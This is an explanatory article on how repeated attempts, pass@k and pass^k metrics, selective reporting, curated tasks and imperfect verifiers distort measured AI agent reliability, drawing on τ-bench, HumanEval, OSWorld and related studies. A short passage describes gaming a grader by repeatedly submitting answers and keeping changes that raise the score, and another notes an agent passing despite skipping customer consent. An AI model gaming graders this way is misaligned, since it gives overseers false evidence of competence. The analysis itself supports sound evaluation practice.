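# How repeated attempts, selective reporting and curated tests inflate measured AI reliability

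## What does a benchmark score say about the next attempt?

An AI system's reliability is how dependably it completes the work people give it. Developers, researchers and buyers mostly judge reliability from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. The headline result is usually the percentage of tasks the system solved. But someone about to use the system wants to know whether it will get the next job right. The percentage is less direct evidence of that than it seems, partly because an average leaves out information and partly because of how people run and report tests.

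Many benchmarks now test agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search function or a customer database, and to software that returns each tool call's result to the model until the job ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness and treats the model and harness together as the thing being tested. An attempt, or run, is one complete try at a task, from a fresh start to a final result. The grader is the check that scores the attempt, and the agent normally cannot see it. A good grader checks what happened in the test environment, regardless of what the agent reported. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its chat by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

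### One task, from request to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates the customer service desk of an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also say that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

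In a successful attempt, the agent might find Davis's account by her name and postcode, open the order and look up the cheaper beds and chairs. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The agent works out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tells her so, gets her agreement and files the return. The grader compares the final database with the single correct end state, in which the only change is the bottle's return, refunded to the right credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The attempt passes only if both checks succeed, and there is no partial credit.

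Yao and colleagues acknowledge that even this careful grader would pass an agent that broke the shop's policy by filing the return without waiting for Davis to agree.

### Why the next attempt can differ

An agent that completes a task once may fail when given the same task again, with the same customer and the same database. The most familiar reason is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text.

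A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to always choose the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removed the 0.1, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it returns 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Server load can therefore slightly change the calculation, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model chooses.

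He tested this by sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When he substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. These routines were slower. In a separate trial, a batch of work that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of them.

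A difference in wording too small to matter to a reader, like "Queens" versus "New York City", can decide whether an agent succeeds, because everything the agent does later builds on what it has already written. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent on a repair to Django, a widely used web framework. At temperature 0, both runs began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run searched only one file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

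Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts by running twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 coding tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread, and it lowered one model's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The test environment also adds variation. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on a coding benchmark when the engineers removed the memory limits than when they enforced them strictly. Under the strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that might otherwise have succeeded. The engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, but they did not formally measure this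 effect.

Scores can also vary because of the grader, which for open-ended work is often a language model too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, researchers graded the same recorded attempts three times. The scores of two agents varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. When two agents made fresh attempts, the standard deviations were similar, at 1.21 and 0.70 points. These variations were small and did not change the ranking of the models. However, results on individual tasks can change a good deal even when the total score is stable.

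### Two agents that both score 80%

Two agents can both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks in different ways. One, the all-or-nothing agent, solves the same 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20. The other, the four-in-five agent, has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 80%, which is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. The per-task success rate, which is the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds, is either 100% or 0% for the all-or-nothing agent and 80% on every task for the four-in-five agent.

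Suppose one agent always passes the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of passing each task. Both pass about 80 tasks in a single run, so it takes a second run to tell them apart. The first agent repeats its results exactly. The second changes its result on about 32 tasks, because a pass followed by a failure has probability 0.8 × 0.2, and so does a failure followed by a pass. Its total typically moves by only a few points.

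Now put each agent on the customer service desk. With the all-or-nothing agent, a customer whose request is of the wrong kind gets nowhere, however often she asks. But the staff can learn which requests those are and send them to a person, and everyone else gets dependable service. With the four-in-five agent no request is hopeless and none is safe. A customer who makes the same request on five days has about a one-in-three chance of getting it right all five times. Asking again usually works, provided that somebody notices the failure, and the staff have no list of bad requests to divert. (Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do, each averaged over tasks.)

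Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also criticize averages in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often at random. They adopt the view from aviation and nuclear engineering that a system that fails in expected ways is preferable even to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. The argument is strongest when a system runs unsupervised, because its output takes effect before anyone checks it.

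Real agents fall somewhere between the two imaginary ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. About 19.5% of its attempts succeeded overall. If it had the same 19.5% chance on every task, we would expect it to fail all eight attempts on about 23 tasks and succeed in all eight on practically none, so this agent is closer to the all-or-nothing one. Other agents also get different results on the same task. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs of agents that operate websites can have nearly identical totals but differ on many individual tasks.

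### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far the tasks have stayed the same, but the next customer will probably bring a different task from Mei Davis's. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two things people mean by a score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance over all the potential questions that resemble those in the test. The same percentage often serves as the estimate of both, but it is a more uncertain estimate of generalized accuracy, because the test questions are only a sample of those that someone could have asked.

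Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula. Suppose a benchmark has M tasks, drawn at random from a wider population, and the agent makes N attempts at each. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the average score has the variance

(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the per-task success rates across the population, and q is the population average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance due to luck in a single attempt at a task with success rate ρ. More attempts shrink q/N but not τ², so only adding tasks reduces the contribution of both terms. For benchmark accuracy, τ² drops out because the tasks are fixed, and enough attempts can make the remaining uncertainty arbitrarily small.

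The two imaginary agents are the extreme cases. For the four-in-five agent, τ² is zero and q is 0.16. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 4 points, and 100 attempts at each reduce it to 0.4. For the all-or-nothing agent, q is zero and τ² is 0.16. A single run shows that its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but the standard error for generalized accuracy remains 4 points however many runs are added, because repeating the same tasks gives no new information about how the agent handles unseen ones.

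Milletarì and Kundu also simulated an intermediate case, with 20 tasks, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and 20 attempts at each task. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks. An analyst who mistook the 400 attempts for 400 separate tasks would have reported a standard error of 2.5 points. By the formula, even unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points.

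Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who picked the higher scorer of such a pair would have good evidence that it was better on the benchmark's questions, but much weaker evidence that it was better on others. The summary also describes a milder version of the two imaginary agents. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of logical validity. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from question to question.

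All of this assumes that the benchmark's tasks are representative of the tasks that matter. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative mix. An agent that succeeds on 20% of hard requests and 80% of easy ones scores 35% when three quarters of the requests are hard, and 65% when three quarters are easy.

### Three departures from deployment

A test can also differ from deployment in how many attempts it allows, which results its developers publish and which tasks they include. A benchmark might let a coding agent write five repairs for the same bug and count the bug as fixed if any of them passes the hidden tests. An engineer who asks for one repair and installs it is relying on the first attempt alone.

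A company might test eight versions of its agent and announce the best one's score. That version may have led partly because it is more capable and partly because it had a lucky run, and the luck won't carry over when customers use it.

A team building a customer service benchmark might reasonably drop every request that two reviewers interpreted differently, because no grader could score it fairly. But customers will still send such requests, and the agent will have to handle them. If a team instead keeps only the tasks that earlier systems failed, the score will understate how well the agent would do on ordinary work.

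## How much do extra attempts raise a score?

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task, and a tester lets it try three times, each time from a fresh start. The agent has about a 97% chance of passing if one success is enough, but only about a 34% chance if all three attempts have to succeed. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k ("pass at k"), and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k ("pass hat k").

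For a single task, both follow from the per-task success rate p, provided that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case there is at least one success, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

All k attempts succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = pᵏ

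*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the example of a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^3) is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, but for ten attempts they are 99.999% and 2.8%.

### Where the two measures came from

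Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a computer can check an answer by running it. Much of the earlier work compared generated code with a reference solution as text, which marks "if (b)" wrong when the reference has "if (b == true)", although the two do the same thing. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) ran the programs instead. Their system turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description in plain English, into C++. It translated 84% to 87% of individual lines correctly, but the programs averaged almost 15 lines, and only about a quarter worked when the system used its first choice for every line. When it could try up to 100 combinations of translations, it succeeded on 44.7% of programs. They called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials allowed.

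Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the name pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and credited the method to Kulal's group. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. They argued for counting this way because programmers also try something, run it and fix it, and drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly approximates this process.

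Most of the gain from extra attempts comes from problems that the model rarely solves in one. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that Codex solves in a single attempt 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time, an average of 36%. With 100 independent attempts at each, Codex would almost certainly solve the first two at least once and would have a 39% chance of solving the third, which raises the average to 80%.

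"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also reports that the best sampling temperature depends on k, the number of attempts. For one of the paper's smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. A high pass@100 may therefore come from a setting that no one would choose for a system that gets one try.

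Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k along with τ-bench because a customer service agent can't discard its failures the way a programmer can throw away 99 bad functions and keep the good one. If a refund goes to the wrong card, it doesn't help the customer that another conversation would have gone better. Their repeated attempts keep the request and the database the same and vary only the wording of the conversation, so pass^k measures how well an agent copes with different conversations about the same request.

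### Raising an average to a power

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded in 61.2% of its attempts at the retail tasks, and its measured pass^8 was a little under 25%. The formulas hold for one task at a time, so calculating pass^8 means raising each task's p to the eighth power and then averaging the results. Using the average success rate as p would wrongly give 0.612⁸, or 2%.

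METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate. For one agent built on GPT-5, the 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

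An agent that always solves one third of its tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest has an average success rate of 50%. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁸), or 66.5%. Its pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5⁸, or 33.5%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has the same average, but its pass@8 is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%. Seven extra attempts therefore add 16.5 points to the first agent's score and 49.6 points to the second's. About half of the first agent's gain comes from the second attempt, and its score can never exceed two thirds because it always fails the remaining tasks.

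For k = 2 there is an exact formula for the error. Let μ be the average success rate and τ² the variance of the per-task success rates, as in the formula for generalized accuracy. Then

pass^2 = μ² + τ²  and  pass@2 = 1 − (1 − μ)² − τ²

The four-in-five agent has no variation between tasks, so its pass^2 is 64% and its pass@2 is 96%. For the all-or-nothing agent, the variance between tasks, τ², is 0.16, and both measures are 80% because repeating a task never changes the result. For any k above 1, using the average alone overstates pass@k and understates pass^k whenever some tasks are harder for the agent than others.

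The errors can be very large. Bjarnason and colleagues computed both measures from ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. The table compares the results for two of their agents, each an open model in a particular harness, with what the averages alone would suggest.

| Agent | Single-attempt success rate | pass@5, measured | pass@5, from the average | pass^5, measured | pass^5, from the average |
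|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found a similar spread on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. So it had mixed results on roughly 42% and never solved the other 22%.

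Whether a task counts as "always" or "never" solved depends on how many attempts the evaluator made. METR currently runs six per task. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six attempts more than half the time, so an "always" group probably includes some tasks the agent would eventually fail.

Raising the average to the power k does give the chance that an agent completes k different tasks drawn at random. METR's agent has a 50% chance of success on each random draw, so its chance of completing eight in a row is 0.4%, even though its pass^8 is 33.5%. The two measures are easy to confuse. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, which is right only if all eight ask for the same thing.

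### Estimating the measures from recorded attempts

Evaluators do not know p. What they have for each task is a record of n attempts, of which c succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass^k replaces p with c/n and gives (c/n)ᵏ, which is the formula in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. Yao and colleagues use another one:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The ratio is the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues had already given the counterpart for pass@k, the share of sets that contain at least one success:

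pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The choice of estimator can make a large difference. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at a task. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight attempts all succeed, is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The two estimators differ in the same way as drawing balls from a bag with and without replacement. The plug-in estimator is like putting each ball back, so every draw has an 80% chance of being a success, and the same recorded success can count several times. Without replacement, each success drawn leaves fewer behind, so the chance of drawing another falls from 8/10 on the first draw to 7/9 on the second and 1/3 on the eighth. The product of all eight fractions is 1/45.

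Drawing without replacement gives an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any set of k separate attempts has probability pᵏ of all succeeding, so the share of sets in which every attempt succeeds is also pᵏ on average. If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%. In the ten-attempt experiment, the estimate is 100% when all ten attempts succeed, 20% when nine do, 2.2% when eight do and zero otherwise. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these estimates average 16.8%. The plug-in estimates average 28.7%, because a lucky run raises them by more than an unlucky run lowers them.

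Ten attempts are too few to support either 2.2% or 16.8% as an estimate for this agent on this task, and the first is not a better guess than the second. With 8 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which corresponds to pass^8 values from 0.2% to 82%. The unbiased estimator is worth using because benchmarks average over many tasks. With 100 tasks on which the agent has an 80% chance of success, and ten attempts at each, either estimator has a standard error of about 3 points. But the plug-in estimate will be 12 points too high on average, and adding tasks will not correct that.

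For pass@k, the plug-in estimate errs in the other direction and is too low. If one of ten attempts succeeded and k is 5, half of the possible sets of five contain the success, so the unbiased estimate is 50%, but the plug-in estimate is 41%. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall persists even when the number of attempts is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as attempts accumulate, so a team that used the plug-in formula could seem to improve its model just by sampling more.

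The unbiased estimators need at least k attempts per task, so METR's six attempts per task are too few to estimate pass^8 without further assumptions. With exactly k attempts, the estimates are noisy because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of a newer type of language model, recommends making between two and four times k attempts. On a benchmark of 974 problems, the study's worst-case margins of error were 1.4 and 2.0 points in two settings.

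That precision comes mostly from averaging over hundreds of problems. For a single task with an 80% success rate, going from 10 attempts to 16 only reduces the standard deviation of the pass^8 estimate from 30 percentage points to 21. Measuring whether an agent is dependable on one task therefore takes far more attempts per task than measuring a benchmark average.

Detecting small differences between agents takes many benchmark runs, even at k = 1. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, a calculation of how much data is needed to detect an effect of a given size. On their 500 coding tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

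### What the system learns between attempts

The formulas so far describe blind repeats, in which each attempt starts from scratch. HumanEval works this way, but its scoring uses hidden tests to identify the attempts that worked, and a user may not have such tests. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. A programmer using Codex for autocompletion has usually written no tests for the next function and wants to see one suggestion, not 100. When the researchers had a later version of Codex choose among its 100 attempts by its own average confidence, it solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when the oracle chose and 37.7% with a single attempt. To get closer to the oracle's score, a deployed system needs its own verifier, a check that can accept or reject an attempt.

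A tester can also tell the agent that it failed. In an experiment on OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this whenever the benchmark's grader rejected a result, and told the agent to try again, up to five times. The share of tasks solved rose from 57.6% to 64.5% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 50.8% to 62.3% for Kimi 2.5.

Telling an agent only that its answer is wrong can improve its chance of succeeding on a later attempt. Someone guessing at random among four options, without feedback, has a 58% chance of choosing the right one within three guesses. If they are told after each wrong guess and rule that option out, the chance is 75%. An agent that isn't told it is wrong also knows it can stop. Without a grader, an agent does not know whether to try again or keep its result. A customer may complain, but perhaps only after the wrong order has shipped.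 Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failure and starts over, reasoning that a real agent has one chance to serve the user.

More detailed feedback raised scores further. In another version of the OSWorld experiment, a language model playing the user had access to the grader's criteria and told the agent what was wrong with its result. GPT-5 then reached 73.0%, Claude 77.4% and Kimi 72.7%. Some of this gain probably came from clearing up vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grader would check, GPT-5 solved 68.1% of the tasks in a single attempt, more than it had solved with the original wording, less detailed feedback and up to five retries.

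The most generous rule would let a system submit answers to the grader until one passed. SPoC comes close but caps the number of trials. In each trial, the system may compile one program and run it on public tests, and it can use the compiler's error messages to decide what to change. At the end it submits a single program, which must also pass hidden tests. The error messages are realistic because most programmers have a compiler, but ready-made tests are less so, since somebody has to work out the correct outputs before the program exists.

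Kulal and colleagues also calculated the highest score their system could reach with unlimited attempts. On one of their two test sets, using the system's first choice for every line produced a working program 17.8% of the time, and trying every combination of its choices could raise that to at most 55.2%. On the other, the figures were 30.7% and 71.4%. In the remaining programs, at least one line had no correct translation among the system's 100 candidates, so more attempts would not help. With unlimited attempts, a score therefore measures only how often a correct program is among the system's guesses, however unlikely it is to come first.

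A system with unlimited access to a grader can also work out the answers from its scores. On a quiz of ten true-or-false questions where the grader returns the total after each submission, a system could answer "true" to everything and then change one answer at a time, keeping each change that raised the total. It would get a perfect score within eleven submissions without knowing anything about the subject.

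## When can a deployed system retry as well?

Some products get several tries at a job. A coding agent can write a repair, run the project's tests and start again if any fail, so the engineer sees only a version that passed. Scoring only the agent's first draft would understate the quality of the repairs the engineer receives.

An evaluator can give an agent that retries in deployment full credit without using pass@k. The retries are part of how the product works, so they belong inside a single attempt. The evaluator runs the whole procedure once, including any discarded drafts, and grades only the final result. That score would equal pass@k if the procedure picked a correct draft whenever it had one, so how close a real system comes depends on how well its verifier identifies correct drafts.

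### What retrying until acceptance delivers

Suppose a system keeps trying until its verifier accepts something. Each attempt is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts correct work at a rate s and wrong work at a rate f. A single attempt therefore produces accepted correct work with probability ps and accepted wrong work with probability (1 − p)f. In every other case the verifier rejects the attempt and the system starts again from the same position. So the chance that the accepted result is correct is

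ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not include the number of retries. Allowing more retries makes the user more likely to get a result, but that result is no more likely to be right. The table assumes a verifier that accepts all correct work (s = 1) and 5% of wrong work.

| Success rate of one attempt | Accepted results that are correct | Average number of attempts | Highest f that would give 99.9% |
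|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 10.3 | 0.005% |
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 1.05 | 1.9% |

This is a real gain. The best of the three systems goes from one error in 20 jobs to about one in 380, and it rarely needs a second attempt. The weakest becomes ten times as accurate, but half of the answers it delivers are still wrong. To reach 99.9% accuracy, it would need a verifier that passed only about one in 19,000 wrong answers.

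Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that the work is correct by s/f, which is 20 in the table. A system that is right 95% of the time starts at 19 to 1 and ends at 380 to 1. To reach 99.9%, or 999 to 1, it would need a verifier with a ratio of about 53. Rejecting good work also lowers the final odds. They would halve if s fell to 50%, because each needless retry gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. False rejections are harmless, apart from the lost time, only if the verifier never accepts wrong work.

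Real systems also limit the number of attempts. The 5% agent has a pass@10 of 40%. If it were limited to ten attempts and used the verifier in the table, it would deliver correct work on 33% of tasks, wrong work on 31% and nothing on the other 36%. Its pass@10 would still be 40% if it delivered no wrong work.

### Why later retries are riskier

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the verifier is equally likely to miss any wrong answer. Neither assumption holds for a mixed workload. If half the tasks are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% rate, the average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that 95% of accepted results will be correct. That is right for results the verifier accepts on the first try, since most of them come from easy tasks. But if the system retries until every task has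 an accepted result, 99.7% of the easy results and 51% of the hard ones will be correct, or about 75% overall.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, built a model of this kind with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the HumanEval programming problems. They classed 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, a program accepted at the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% at the second and 42% at the third. One rejection raises the chance that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even when computing is free.

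They also tested this directly by having each model write 200 programs per problem. They used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to check which accepted programs were really correct. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. The best number was zero when they raised the harm far enough.

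Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the ordinary tests. For several, that share was so large that unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests for that problem contained only whole numbers, so they would accept the same mistake on every attempt.

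Stroebl and colleagues found that for some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. They could not explain why these models differed from the others. They also used tests that people had written, but a deployed system often has to write its own, which may reject good programs as well as accept bad ones.

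The models in that study are now old, and better ones start from a higher p, but researchers still treat the verifier as the limit. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites the bound set by verifier errors as the reason the number of attempts matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proposes measuring a verifier's errors before deciding how much to rely on it. It also allows for shared errors, since different models may fail on the same tasks and a verifier may repeat a misjudgment when asked again. Two checks that each miss 5% of wrong answers would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same ones. A single overall error rate may not help much either, because a verifier's strength can vary from question to question and its users often have no correct answers to measure it against, as *FUSE* (2026) points out.

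### Voting and ranking

A system without a trustworthy verifier can still make n attempts and keep the one that a selection rule ranks highest, a method called best-of-n. The rule may be a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. A rule that only ranks the attempts always returns one of them, even if all n are wrong, whereas a verifier can reject them all.

Majority voting needs no scoring at all. The system answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. If each of five answers is correct with probability 80%, independently of the others, at least three are correct with probability

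10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

That covers the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree. If they scatter, two correct votes may be enough to win.

The calculation applies to the four-in-five agent, which has an 80% chance on every task. The all-or-nothing agent gains nothing from voting, because all five votes are wrong on the 20 tasks it cannot do. Voting can also make an agent less accurate. If an agent has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, five votes lower its chance to 32%. Repeating the same wrong answer is common when part of the question is misleading, because every attempt starts from the same question.

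*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy is lost when a single answer must be selected from many. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and on 98.44% with 10,000. The study then selected one answer per problem by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 improved the accuracy of these methods by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 40.50% to 41.41%. On the hard problems, as few as 1% of the answers were correct, and generating more answers does not make a rare answer the most common one.

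The gap came from those selection methods as much as from the problems. On an easier set of problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions that had reached the correct answer and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. A better verifier could have used that reasoning to identify correct answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* describes later work that closed part of the gap by combining several weak verifiers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a proof that methods with a verifier outperform those without one.

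Voting is awkward for software because two correct repairs may have almost no lines in common. ByteDance's coding agent first discards repairs that break a project's existing tests, then groups the rest by syntactic equivalence and favors the largest group. Its developers concede that a correct repair can fail some of those tests. If every candidate fails, the agent keeps them all and votes among them, so it always returns a repair.

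*CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system that writes a test along with each repair. It makes ten repairs per problem, runs the tests on all of them and keeps the three that pass the most. Another agent then writes new tests to tell those three apart, and picks one. The system fixed 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. This is a single-attempt success rate for the whole system, because it submitted one repair per problem and chose it without using the benchmark's hidden tests.

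### What a second try cannot undo

A verifier is useful only if the system can discard the attempts that the verifier rejects. Mathematical proof is the best case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so f is practically zero, and a failed attempt harms no one. The system can make 10,000 attempts and keep one that works. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because the checker only tests whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

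Code comes next, as long as the attempts run on a copy of the project. Much depends on the quality of the tests, which is often poorer than people assume. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software faults, the same repair could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. This might happen when a program returns items in no fixed order, and a system that keeps trying gets many chances to pass by luck. They found the opposite fault in a set of competitive programming problems, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

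But a deployed agent cannot always retry a refund. The shop allows only one return or exchange for Mei Davis's order, so if an agent files the wrong one, it cannot file another. The τ-bench researchers can restore the database and run her request again, but the shop cannot. If someone notices the mistake, the shop might reverse a payment by hand, at some cost.

Even so, most of the work on her request is repeatable. An agent can look up the order, work out the two savings and draft the return as often as needed, because only filing the return changes anything. A careful design would put the verifier just before that step. Ordinary code could confirm that the order exists, that the policy permits the return and that the money goes to the right card. But like the benchmark's grader, it could not easily check whether Davis had agreed.

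A deployed system can retry a message only before sending it, because a correction arrives after the recipient has read the mistake. In a live conversation, the system can draft five replies and send the best one, but once the customer answers, it has to continue from there. It can run the whole conversation five times and keep the best run only in a simulator.

For decisions like these, some developers have the system consult a person instead of retrying. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, the agent makes sensible assumptions when a user does not reply to a question, but waits for an answer when the decision is consequential. This protects the user only if the agent recognizes which decisions are consequential.

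### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure when one success is enough and failures waste only computing time. A mathematician looking for a proof does not care that 99 attempts failed if the hundredth passes the checker. The same is true of someone looking for a faster algorithm or a stronger material, as long as a test can confirm the result.

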